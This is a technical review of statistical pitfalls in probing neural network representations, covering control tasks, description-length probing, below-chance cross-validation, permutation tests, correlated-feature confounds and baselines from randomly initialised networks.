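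The right control depends on what a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an internal state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run leads to the right answer. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

One control in that paper gives all states at the same position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so position predicts the shuffled labels as well as it did the real ones. The main probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone cannot explain the probes' success.

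### Measuring description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, while Bob has only the vectors. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability *q*, Alice can send that label in −log₂ *q* bits. Summed over all labels, this is the probe's cross-entropy. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to communicate the probe.

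The online code does this by letting Bob train the probe himself. Alice sends the first *t*₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes. Both then train the same probe on these labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1 | its vectors),

where *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. Voita and Titov start with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly and so gets a long code. Their alternative, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly and removes units that are not worth their cost.

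If the concept is absent, the online code cannot on average be shorter than the entropy of the labels, because each probe predicts labels that were not in its training data. For 10,000 examples, the minimum is 10,000 bits for a balanced concept and 4,690 bits for a 90/10 concept. Voita and Titov also report compression relative to a uniform code, which would use 10,000 bits in both cases. A 90/10 concept can therefore show a compression of 2.1 without any signal, so the entropy is a better baseline than the uniform code.

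In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment, a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units was trained on ELMo's first layer. Its accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the control tags, but the online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the control tags. The variational code cut the probe's hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real task, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second layers, but not their ranking by code length.

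The two measures conflicted most clearly on ELMo's embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Control accuracy was higher there than real accuracy (96.3% against 93.7%), but the control code was much longer (302 against 173 kilobits). Voita and Titov call the accuracy result wrong, but I think it reflects how fully the layer determines each tag. The embedding layer does determine the control tag more fully, because that tag depends only on the word, while the real tag also depends on context. The control code is longer because the control tags follow no general rule and have to be learned word by word.

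### Scores below chance

Flexible probes and selection push scores up, but scores can also fall far below chance when nothing is encoded. For example, suppose 50 sentence pairs contain a negation word and 50 do not, and a "probe" always predicts the more common label in its training data. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests the probe on each pair after training it on the other 99. When the held-out pair contains negation, the training data has 49 pairs with negation and 50 without, so the probe predicts "no negation". The reverse happens when the held-out pair lacks negation, so every prediction is wrong and the accuracy is 0%. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, credit this observation to Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995).

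An ordinary logistic probe that has learned to give the vectors no weight fails in the same way. It outputs a probability of 49/99 for every held-out pair with negation and 50/99 for every held-out pair without it. If the researcher pools the outputs from all folds, the AUROC is 0 as well. Cross-entropy is a better guide here because it is 0.703, only slightly worse than the chance value of 0.693.

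Balancing the classes within each fold prevents this particular failure but leaves a related one. Let *D* be the difference between the class means in the whole dataset, and *D*_train and *D*_test the differences in its two parts. If the classes are balanced in both parts, then

*n*_train *D*_train + *n*_test *D*_test = *n* *D*.

When *D* is close to zero, *D*_train and *D*_test tend to point in opposite directions, so a probe that learns the training difference gets the test examples wrong. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) uses this dependence to explain below-chance results in small samples with weak effects. In a blog post about the paper, Etzel (2016) illustrates the dependence with 12 random numbers per class and class means of 0.1 and −0.1. In one fold, the class means of the four held-out examples per class were in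 reverse order, and the classifier got one of the eight right. Jamalabadi and colleagues found that scores in small samples with weak effects have a long tail below chance, while the most common scores are above chance.

Data processing can make *D* exactly or nearly zero. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. When they used regression to subtract the effect of brain size from the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy was lower than it should have been, and in some scenarios significantly below chance. The regression had left less signal than random data would contain by luck. Fitting the regression on only the training part of each fold removed the bias. Choosing a subset of people with matched brain sizes biased accuracy upward, because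 it tended to discard people who were hard to classify.

Concept removal has the same pitfall. If a researcher fits LEACE on all 10,000 examples and then splits them into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, *D* is exactly zero and *D*_test is −4 times *D*_train. With 768-dimensional vectors that otherwise contain no trace of the concept, a newly trained least-squares probe would classify only about 30% of the test examples correctly. The low score would come entirely from including the test data when fitting LEACE.

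An experiment's design can have a similar effect. Görgen and colleagues describe four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement doesn't depend on the condition and is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second, so both conditions average 15. Holding out a run in which A came first leaves training averages of 16.7 for A and 13.3 for B. The classifier therefore labels the higher value A and gets both held-out trials wrong. It also gets both wrong when any other run is held out, so accuracy is 0%. Holding out two runs at a time, one in each order, brings accuracy to exactly 50%.

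Sometimes a score below chance indicates information about the concept. In the earlier example with four clusters, a hypothesis contains negation when *u* and *c* have the same sign. If the cluster at (1, 1) is held out, a linear probe can separate the other three by predicting "negation" only near (−1, −1), but it then misclassifies the entire held-out cluster. The same happens when any of the other clusters is held out. Görgen and colleagues cite work by Kowalczyk on this effect, called "antilearning", in which a dataset's structure gives many classifiers below-chance scores.

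Sampling noise is enough to explain a score of 47% on 200 examples. Etzel takes scores seriously below chance, such as less than 45% when chance is 50%, as a sign that something is wrong. She advises checking the labels, the balance of the folds and whether the same pipeline can detect something obvious. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables and on simulated data without an effect. In their example, the analysis also gives 0% when the input is the trial number, which identifies the cause.

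Another check is to freeze one probe and test it on a large new sample. The majority-vote probe returns to 50% there, because its errors came from the way the folds were made. If a frozen probe still scores 30%, reversing its answers gives 70%, so its answers contain information about the concept in the new sample. The relation between vectors and labels must then differ between the training data and the new data.

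### The permutation test

Because the spread of signal-free scores depends on the data, the probe and the method of testing, it is often best to measure it directly. A permutation test shuffles the labels among the examples, repeats the analysis and records the score. Shuffling breaks any link between vectors and labels but keeps the vectors, the base rate and the probe the same. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is

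*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (*B* + 1).

The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so *p* can never be zero. If 30 of 999 shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, *p* is 31/1,000, or 0.031. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* repeats the full six-fold cross-validation for each of 100 shuffles, so the smallest possible *p* is 1/101.

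If the researcher reports the best of 12 layers, each shuffle should also train probes on all 12 and keep the highest score. The null scores then include the advantage from selection. They also account for the similarity between layers, which the Bonferroni correction does not. Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend reporting p-values from these shuffles instead of relying on accuracy, because the distribution of null scores can be too lopsided for standard tests. Etzel agrees with the advice but suspects a problem with how they shuffled, because their null distributions have odd shapes.

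A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the score, including chance patterns that a flexible probe has fit. It does not show that the probe uses the concept rather than something correlated with it, and it is a poor measure of the effect's size. For example, 51% accuracy on 10,000 test examples is significant at the 5% level.

A large p-value does not establish that the concept is absent, either. A probe with a true accuracy of 53% would pass the 56% threshold on 200 examples only about 18% of the time. A confidence interval is more useful here because it shows how large an effect is still consistent with the data.

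The test also assumes that, if the concept were absent, any shuffled labelling would be as likely as the real one. This assumption fails when the data are grouped. Suppose ten men and ten women each wrote 100 tweets, and a researcher splits the tweets at random into training and test data. A probe that learns each author's style and gender from the training tweets can label that author's test tweets correctly, even if nothing in the vectors distinguishes men from women in general. Shuffling the labels tweet by tweet breaks the link between author and label, so the null scores centre on 50% and the real score looks highly significant.

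BCCN Munich's *multivariate classification of neuroimaging data*, a summary of a study by Jamalabadi and colleagues, describes this bias and proposes shuffling whole groups. If all 100 tweets by an author still share a label after the shuffle, the probe can exploit authorship under the shuffled labels too, which raises the null scores. Hewitt and Liang's control task works similarly, with words in place of authors. Researchers can also avoid the problem by testing only on authors absent from the training data.

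## Correlated features raise accuracy when the concept's own features are missing

As the example with 100 sentence pairs showed, a probe can predict negation from a representation that encodes only contradiction. The probe's score then depends mainly on how often the two labels agree in its dataset, and a researcher who knows both labels can calculate that score in advance.

### An experiment with the concept left out

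Kumar and colleagues trained networks that had no reason to encode a concept and then probed for it. They did this with two datasets.

The first dataset, Synthetic-Text, consists of 1,000 sentences, and the main task is to detect number words. Each sentence contains either ten random number words, such as "fifteen" and "hundred", or ten other words, such as "glove" and "river". The concept is sentence length, and long sentences contain ten extra copies of "pad". The network sums the words' pretrained 100-dimensional vectors and passes the result through a hidden layer of 50 units. The second dataset is MultiNLI, where the network is RoBERTa, the main task is to detect contradiction, and the concept is negation.

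To obtain a clean classifier, they trained each network only on examples that shared one value of the concept. On MultiNLI, for example, they used only pairs without a negation word, so negation could not help the network predict contradiction. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe for the concept on datasets containing both values.

These datasets differed in their predictive correlation κ, the share of examples whose two labels agree. Kumar and colleagues call these examples (contradictions with negation, and other pairs without it) the majority group, and the rest the minority group. They varied κ from 0.5 to nearly 1 by changing the sizes of the groups.

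At κ = 0.5, the probe's accuracy was about 50% on both datasets, as expected if the concept were absent. Accuracy rose steadily as κ increased, even though nobody had retrained the network to encode the concept. Early probes in the removal experiments on tweets showed the same pattern. In those experiments, the concepts were the tweet author's gender and race, and the main tasks were detecting mentions of other users and predicting sentiment.

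For comparison, probing a MultiNLI representation that did contain negation gave an accuracy of about 94.5% at κ = 0.5, which rose further with κ but stayed below 98%. High accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a representation contains negation. A score of 95% could come from a representation with negation at κ = 0.5, or from one that encodes only contradiction at κ = 0.95.

### Why the accuracy follows κ

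Suppose the representation is a single number *m*, which is +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, and both labels are balanced. A negation word appears in a share κ of the pairs with *m* = +1 and a share 1 − κ of those with *m* = −1.

As with a signal-free probe, the output with the lowest expected cross-entropy for each value of *m* is the share of examples with that value that have the concept. The best probe therefore outputs κ for contradictions and 1 − κ for other pairs. A linear probe does this with *b* = 0 and a weight of log(κ/(1 − κ)) on *m*. At κ = 0.5 the weight is zero, so the probe outputs 0.5 for every pair.

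If κ is above 0.5, the probe predicts "negation" for every contradiction and "no negation" for everything else. These predictions are correct exactly when the two labels agree, so the probe's accuracy is κ. At κ = 0.8, the weight is 1.39, the outputs are 0.8 and 0.2, and the cross-entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500. A more flexible probe could not do better, because *m* takes only two values.

Real networks encode the main-task label less perfectly. Let the sign of *m* match the contradiction label with probability *a*, whether or not the hypothesis contains negation. The probe is right if *m* is correct and the labels agree, or if *m* is wrong and the labels disagree. Its accuracy is therefore

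*a*κ + (1 − *a*)(1 − κ) = 1/2 + 2(*a* − 1/2)(κ − 1/2).

With *a* = 0.9 and κ = 0.8, this gives 74%. For balanced labels, κ is the highest accuracy any probe can reach if the representation contains no information about the concept beyond the main-task label. A held-out score clearly above κ requires other information.

### The probe's spuriousness score

Accuracy within each group is more informative than overall accuracy. A probe that uses only a perfect contradiction feature is right on every example in the majority group and wrong on every example in the minority group. If the feature is imperfect, with *a* = 0.9, the probe's accuracy is 90% on the majority group and 10% on the minority group. A probe that detects negation itself should do about equally well on both.

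Kumar and colleagues turn this difference into a spuriousness score,

ψ = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc\*(minority)|.

Here Acc is the minority-group accuracy of the probe under study, and Acc\* is that of a clean probe. They train the clean probe on examples with a single main-task label, such as contradictions only, so that contradiction cannot help it predict negation. If the clean probe scores 95%, a probe that scores 90% has a ψ of 0.05, and one that scores 10% has a ψ of 0.89.

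The scores rose with κ whether the concept was absent or present. On MultiNLI, they ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 when negation was absent and stayed below 0.15 when it was present.

The difference is large, but part of it may come from the choice of reference. If the concept is truly absent, even the clean probe should be only about 50% accurate. Random guessing gives a ψ of 0 with that reference accuracy, but 0.47 with a reference accuracy of 95%. The plotted scores for the absent case are well above zero even at κ = 0.5, where there is no correlation to exploit, which suggests that the reference accuracy was close to 100%. If so, the score reflects both the probe's reliance on the main-task feature and its inability to detect the concept.

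In the minority group, the concept label and the main-task label always disagree, so an accuracy below 50% means the probe's answers match the main-task label more often than the concept label.

Kumar and colleagues checked the corresponding score for main-task classifiers against a more direct measure on Synthetic-Text. They changed a sentence's length and recorded how much the predicted probability of a number word changed. The correlations between the two measures were 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise. This supports the score as a measure of what a classifier uses, but they didn't test the version for probes in this check.

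### Was the concept really absent?

Training on only one value of a concept doesn't reward the network for using the concept, but the network keeps the information it already has about it. RoBERTa had learned from ordinary text, in which "never" changes what a sentence means, before Kumar and colleagues trained it on contradiction. Their negation-free pairs don't penalise the network for retaining that information.

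The design does not even guarantee that the classifier ignores the concept. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for every pair that contains a negation word and 0 for all other pairs. During clean training this number is always 0, so the gradient for its weight in the final layer is also 0. The weight keeps its random starting value, and the number can affect the prediction when a negation word appears.

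Kumar and colleagues took the design from Ravichander and colleagues, who conclude that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even if the task does not need it.

Synthetic-Text raises the same problem in a simpler form. Ten extra copies of "pad" add the same vector to the sum of word vectors ten times. This shift reaches the hidden layer's output unless the layer's weights cancel it or the affected units are inactive. Training on sentences of one length does not favor either outcome.

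The main evidence that the concept is absent is therefore the probe's 50% accuracy at κ = 0.5. But the probe may have been too weak to detect the concept. In the closely related removal experiments, Kumar and colleagues trained each RoBERTa probe for one pass through the data, in batches of 32 and with a learning rate of 0.00001. With 8,000 training pairs, that makes 250 updates. Adam, the usual optimiser for such networks, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so no weight can move much further than 0.0025.

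A probe trained this briefly can find a strong feature and miss a weak one. The probe has one output for each answer, and training can move the two outputs' weights in opposite directions, changing the difference between them by about 0.005 for each number in the vector. If negation shifts all 768 numbers by 0.1, the learned weights can separate the two classes by at most about 0.4 on the log-odds scale. If contradiction shifts them by 0.8, the limit is about 3.

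The 94.5% accuracy in the comparison case shows that a linear probe could detect negation when the representation encoded it strongly, but it doesn't rule out a weaker trace of negation in the clean network. A better check would be to train the probe at κ = 0.5 until its loss stops falling, and to repeat the test with a nonlinear probe.

At κ = 0.5 the probe found no usable trace of negation, and accuracy rose with κ even though the researchers changed only the mix of examples. The most plausible explanation is that the probe used the main-task features, which its errors on the minority group also suggest. The experiment is strong evidence that correlation can create a high score, but weaker evidence that the latent space contained no negation at all.

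### A probe can use a correlated feature without needing it

In the experiment, the main-task feature was the only useful information available to the probe. A probe can also use this feature when the concept's own feature is present and gives 100% accuracy. Lemma 3.1 in the paper by Kumar and colleagues shows this for a max-margin probe, which chooses the boundary that separates the classes with the greatest distance to the nearest example.

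Consider vectors with two numbers. The first, *p*, depends only on negation, and the second, *m*, only on contradiction in the sense that its sign gives the label. The data form four equally large clusters:

| | Contradiction | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | (1, 1) | (3, −1) |
| No negation | (−3, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The sign of *p* identifies negation in every example. A clean probe would use the vertical line *p* = 0 as its boundary, and the nearest examples, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), would be 1 away from it. The diagonal line *p* + *m* = 0 also classifies every example correctly, and it is √2, or about 1.41, from all four clusters. No separating line can be farther from its nearest examples, because it has to pass between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2√2 apart. The max-margin probe therefore gives *p* and *m* equal weight.

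The two labels agree in half of these examples, so κ is 0.5. The diagonal boundary performs better because they agree among the examples closest to the clean boundary.

The lemma generalises this case. It assumes that the representation consists of separate concept and main-task features, that the vectors are centred on zero, and that the concept features alone can classify every example. If the main-task features can also separate the examples nearest the clean boundary by concept, the max-margin probe gives those features nonzero weight.

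The proof tilts the clean boundary slightly. Let the two weights be cos θ and sin θ, and suppose the nearest examples are at distance 1 from the clean boundary. If *m* has size *t* and the right sign for one of these examples, the example's new distance is cos θ + *t* sin θ. For a small angle this is about 1 + *t*θ, so the example moves away from the boundary. Some of the other examples may move closer, but they were further away, so a small enough tilt leaves them beyond distance 1. The smallest distance therefore increases, so the clean boundary cannot be the best one.

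Kumar and colleagues also prove that the condition on the nearest examples is necessary if the concept has only one feature. In the example, moving the cluster at (3, −1) to (1, −1) and the one at (−3, 1) to (−1, 1) would violate this condition. Any tilt would then bring two of the four clusters closer to the boundary, so the vertical line would be best.

On separable data, an ordinary logistic probe approaches the max-margin direction only if training continues indefinitely. In the four-cluster example, the first update from zero weights gives *m* no weight because the four clusters' contributions cancel. As training continues, the nearest clusters dominate the loss and the weight on *m* grows. A briefly trained probe can therefore rely less on features like *m* than a fully trained one, but it is also more likely to miss a weak concept.

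The lemma concerns a concept that is present, but it also affects how we interpret a concept's absence. A probe's weights do not reliably point along the concept's own features, which is a problem for removal methods such as INLP that delete whatever the probe uses.

### The label-only level for AUROC

κ is a suitable reference value for accuracy when the labels are balanced. He and colleagues derive one for AUROC that does not depend on how common the concept is. Let *Z* be the concept label and *W* the main-task label, both 0 or 1, and let π₁ = P(*W* = 1 | *Z* = 1) and π₀ = P(*W* = 1 | *Z* = 0). The association between the labels is

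β = P(*W* = 1 | *Z* = 1) − P(*W* = 1 | *Z* = 0) = π₁ − π₀.

Now use *W* itself as the score for *Z*. Draw one random example with the concept and one without. The first scores higher if its *W* is 1 and the other's is 0, which has probability π₁(1 − π₀). The two tie if both are 1 or both are 0, which has probability π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀). Counting ties as half gives

AUROC = π₁(1 − π₀) + ½[π₁π₀ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₀)] = 1/2 + β/2.

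If β is negative, reversing the score gives 1/2 + |β|/2, a formula that holds for either sign of β. He and colleagues call this label-only level the imputation ceiling.

For a balanced concept with positive β, the level equals κ. The labels agree when both are 1 or both are 0, so

κ = ½π₁ + ½(1 − π₀) = 1/2 + β/2.

In the earlier example with 100 sentence pairs, π₁ is 0.8 and π₀ is 0.2, so β is 0.6, and both κ and the label-only AUROC are 0.8.

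He and colleagues prove that no score computed from the representation can exceed this level if the representation is independent of the concept among examples with the same main-task label. The pairwise definition of AUROC shows why. If the two randomly drawn examples have the same main-task label, the score ranks them no better than chance. If the example with the concept has *W* = 1 and the other has *W* = 0, the first ranks higher with probability *A*, where *A* is the AUROC of the same score for the main task. If the main-task labels are the other way round, the probability is 1 − *A*. The first arrangement is more common than the second by exactly β, so the AUROC for the concept is

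1/2 + β(*A* − 1/2).

For positive β, this is highest at *A* = 1, where it equals the label-only level. A held-out AUROC clearly above that level therefore indicates information about the concept beyond the main-task label, although a lower AUROC does not rule such information out. The formula is the AUROC counterpart of the earlier one for accuracy with an imperfect main-task feature.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

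He and colleagues apply the calculation to 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The main task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the concept is whether the image shows a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Subtracting the 1,253 images that show both from the two totals gives the other counts:

| | Tube | No tube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,253 | 1,943 | 3,196 |
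| No pneumothorax | 170 | 15,871 | 16,041 |
| Total | 1,423 | 17,814 | 19,237 |

Pneumothorax is present in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube, so π₁ is 0.881. It is present in 1,943 of the 17,814 images without one, so π₀ is 0.109. β is therefore 0.771, and the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886.

Measured by accuracy, however, the diagnosis does not help predict whether an image shows a tube. Only 39% of the images with pneumothorax show a tube, and only 1% of those without it do. Both shares are below one half, so the most accurate rule based on the diagnosis is to always answer "no tube". This rule is right on 17,814 of the 19,237 images, or 92.6%, which is the share of images without a tube.

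The two labels agree on 89.0% of the images, so κ is 0.890. Answering "tube" for every pneumothorax gives this accuracy, which is lower than that of never answering "tube". κ is therefore the wrong reference value for accuracy when the concept is this rare. Cross-entropy does reflect the association, since knowing the diagnosis lowers the best achievable loss by 39%, from 0.264 to 0.160.

If an image representation contained only the diagnosis, a probe for the tube would have an accuracy of 92.6%, exactly at chance, and an AUROC of 0.886, far above the chance level of 0.5. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might wrongly conclude that the representation contained no information about tubes, and one who looked at the AUROC might wrongly conclude that it encoded tubes directly.

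Comparing a classifier's AUROC with the label-only level can also show that its score contains information the diagnosis cannot explain. He and colleagues trained a linear classifier for pneumothorax on unedited vectors from RAD-DINO, an image network trained on chest radiographs. The classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis was 0.907. If its score contained no information about chest tubes beyond the diagnosis, the formula above would predict an AUROC of about 0.814 for tubes. The measured AUROC was 0.909, above even the label-only level of 0.886. This fits earlier findings that pneumothorax classifiers use chest tubes as a shortcut.

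### Correlated features without labels

κ and the label-only level both require a label for the correlated feature. In many datasets, nobody knows which correlated features a probe might use. A photograph of a horse often also shows grass or a fence, and a probe for horses can use either.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, estimated how much accuracy correlated features can provide. They studied concept activation vectors, the directions of linear probes' weights in a network's latent space. They used the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 concepts, each a kind of object, such as cars, dogs or buildings. For each concept, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 100 of each.

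They then ran the probe on more images without the object until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing the object. These false positives served as the "positive" examples for a second probe. The second probe for horses, for example, learned to distinguish the images that the first probe had misclassified from ordinary horse-free images, with no labelled horses in either class.

On the same test images, the standard probes had an average accuracy of 81%, and the probes trained without the concept had 74%. Chance was 50%, so the second group achieved 24 of the first group's 31 percentage points above chance. This shows that a probe can do well without being trained on images of the object. It does not show that three quarters of a standard probe's accuracy above chance comes from background features, because some false positives may contain features that are part of the concept, such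 as a cow's legs when the concept is horses.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. The researchers take the 0.62 average as evidence that standard probes rely heavily on correlated features.

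That evidence is weaker than the accuracy result, because their published algorithm uses the same 50 negative images to train both probes. Suppose each probe's direction were the difference between the average vectors of its two classes, and the averages differed only by independent sampling noise. Sharing the negative images would then be enough to give a similarity of about 0.5 in a space with very many dimensions. Sampling noise cannot explain the 74% accuracy on held-out images in the same way.

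Visualisations show that the standard probe for cars also responded to roads and vegetation. Probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of an image, perhaps because sky in the corners indicates an outdoor scene. Probes that used the same weights at every position in the image were less prone to this.

The second probe's training data lacked the concept, but ResNet50 probably encodes many of these objects. The experiment therefore shows how accurate a probe could be if a network had no features for an object but still had features for its surroundings.

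The 74% accuracy that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report suggests that, for concepts with a typical background, probe accuracy may not reveal that a network fails to encode the concept in a linearly accessible form. This casts doubt on their assumption that such a failure is easy to detect because the probe's accuracy will be poor. For these concepts, the accuracy of a probe trained on false positives is a more useful reference value than 50%, though it accounts only for the correlated features that the first probe already uses.

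## Untrained networks and concepts that training did not require

A probe can beat chance even on an untrained network. The network's weights are random, but its vectors still depend on the words it receives, so the probe can learn the concept from its own labelled examples.

### How random layers keep the input readable

Suppose an untrained network gives every word a random 768-dimensional vector of length 1 and represents a sentence by the sum of its words' vectors. A probe for "never" can use the vector of "never" as its weights. In a 20-word sentence that contains "never" once, "never" contributes exactly 1 to the score. Each other word contributes a random amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so the other 19 together add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe is wrong about once in a thousand sentences.

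A probe for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" can use the sum of their four vectors. This doubles the noise to about 0.32, but the probe still labels about 94% of the sentences correctly. The probe learned to group these four words from its labels, since nothing in the network groups them together.

Further random layers don't necessarily destroy this information. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a random matrix **A** with at least as many rows as columns, a linear probe can undo the multiplication. For any weights *w* on the input, the weights *v* = **A**(**A**ᵀ**A**)⁻¹*w* on the output give

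*v* · **A***x* = *w*ᵀ(**A**ᵀ**A**)⁻¹**A**ᵀ**A***x* = *w* · *x*.

The best possible linear accuracy is therefore the same before and after the layer.

Nonlinear layers don't generally erase the input either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a randomly initialised decoder-only transformer, the usual architecture of language models, almost surely gives different prompts different final vectors. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights almost surely miss. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts, such as one in which an attention head copies the first word that differs.

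They also prove that gradient descent preserves this property, because its steps cannot map a continuous distribution of weights into a set of measure zero. In billions of comparisons on six trained models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

If each prompt has a different vector, the vector determines every property that the text determines. The mutual information between the vector and a balanced binary concept determined by the text is then 1 bit, whether or not the network is trained. Training can still change how easily a probe extracts the concept, which V-information measures.

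### Early results with untrained sentence encoders

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) compared sentence encoders, including some untrained networks. One was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence word by word in both directions. Its weights were random, but its inputs were pretrained word vectors. Probes on its output identified the tense of the main verb with 89.2% accuracy, the subject's number (singular or plural) with 85.8% and the object's number with 81.9%, where chance was 50%. On all ten probing tasks, this untrained network outperformed the same architecture trained on natural language inference, the task MultiNLI was built for.

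Averaging the word vectors gave 89.1% on tense, so the LSTM made almost no difference. The probe could not have memorised the main verbs, since none occurred in both the training and the test sentences. But pretrained word vectors encode tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. *No Training Required* (2019) likewise uses random encoders on top of pretrained word vectors to measure how much an encoder gains from training, and attributes most of the power of language systems at the time to the word vectors.

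Another result is harder to explain. Conneau and colleagues replaced a noun or verb with another word in half of the sentences for one task. A probe on the untrained LSTM's vectors detected the replacement with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for averaged word vectors. The researchers suspect that the architecture itself helps. A flaw in the dataset could also contribute, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 38% on the 10,000 test sentences. This is 24 standard errors below chance, so the relation between words and labels must differ between the training and test data.

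Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, varied the amount of data used to train the probe. The table shows their results for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. The last column shows the accuracy of giving each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Probe's training data | Untrained LSTM | Best trained language model | Most frequent tag per word |
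|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the best trained one. It also beat the word-by-word baseline, so its probe must have used information about the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words and their tags. To check, they trained other probes to predict the neighbouring words, and the untrained LSTMs outperformed every trained LSTM.

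Memorisation works only if the same combinations recur, which explains the sharp drop with 1% of the data. A trained network gives similar vectors to words with similar grammatical roles, so its probe needs only a few examples. Training a probe on less data therefore helps to distinguish the two cases, for the same reason that Voita and Titov's online code does.

A probe can score lower on a trained network than on an untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network identified either letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. After they trained the network to recognise one of the two letters, the probe accuracy for the other fell below its untrained level but stayed above chance. A trained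 network may therefore still contain a concept even if a probe for it scores lower than on the untrained network.

### Testing against randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports that, in the experiment with 300 film-review sentences described earlier, a probe trained on the random BERT's vectors predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the spurious correlations in that experiment, but it does not help when a probe on a random network really does score above chance by learning from the words.

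An appendix therefore proposes a test with the same form as a permutation test, but with null scores from probes on networks with newly drawn random weights instead of from shuffled labels. Twenty such networks are enough to reach the 5% level.

For sentiment, the test used 1,000 sentences and a linear probe on each layer of BERT. Every pretrained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the randomised networks. For part of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the randomised networks. Using randomised networks as the baseline instead of random guessing doesn't change the probes' accuracies, but it reduces how much of that accuracy one can credit to BERT's training.

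Training may still have contributed to the sentiment result. The later layers' advantage over the random networks tended to grow with depth, and it might have been significant in a larger sample.

A third experiment used the vectors that Pythia-160m, a small language model, computed for place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers explained significantly more than the random ones. Much of the apparent "world model" was therefore already in the embeddings, but the trained layers preserved or added geographical information that the random layers lacked.

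The share of a score that survives randomisation varies widely in recent studies. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which searches for concepts in the individual dimensions of language models, reports AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68 for three models with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions. It attributes the random models' scores to similarities between input embeddings that random projections preserve.

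*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares randomly initialized and pretrained versions of REVE, a network for brain recordings. On one dataset, the random version's AUROC was 0.691 and the pretrained version's was 0.793, so the random version achieved about 65% of the pretrained version's margin above chance. For distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, the AUROCs were 0.574 and 0.767, and the random version achieved only 28% of the margin.

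### What each null can test

Random weights are only one possible comparison, and the choice determines what a difference in scores means.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a higher score for the trained network indicates |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Architecture and input | Training made the concept easier to decode |
| Layers redrawn, embeddings kept | Architecture, input and trained embeddings | Training the layers made it easier to decode |
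| Embedding layer | Input and trained embeddings | The layers made it easier to decode, through training or architecture |
| Early checkpoint | The same network, less trained | Later training made it easier to decode |
| Classifier on word counts | Input only | The vectors offer the probe more than a list of words does |

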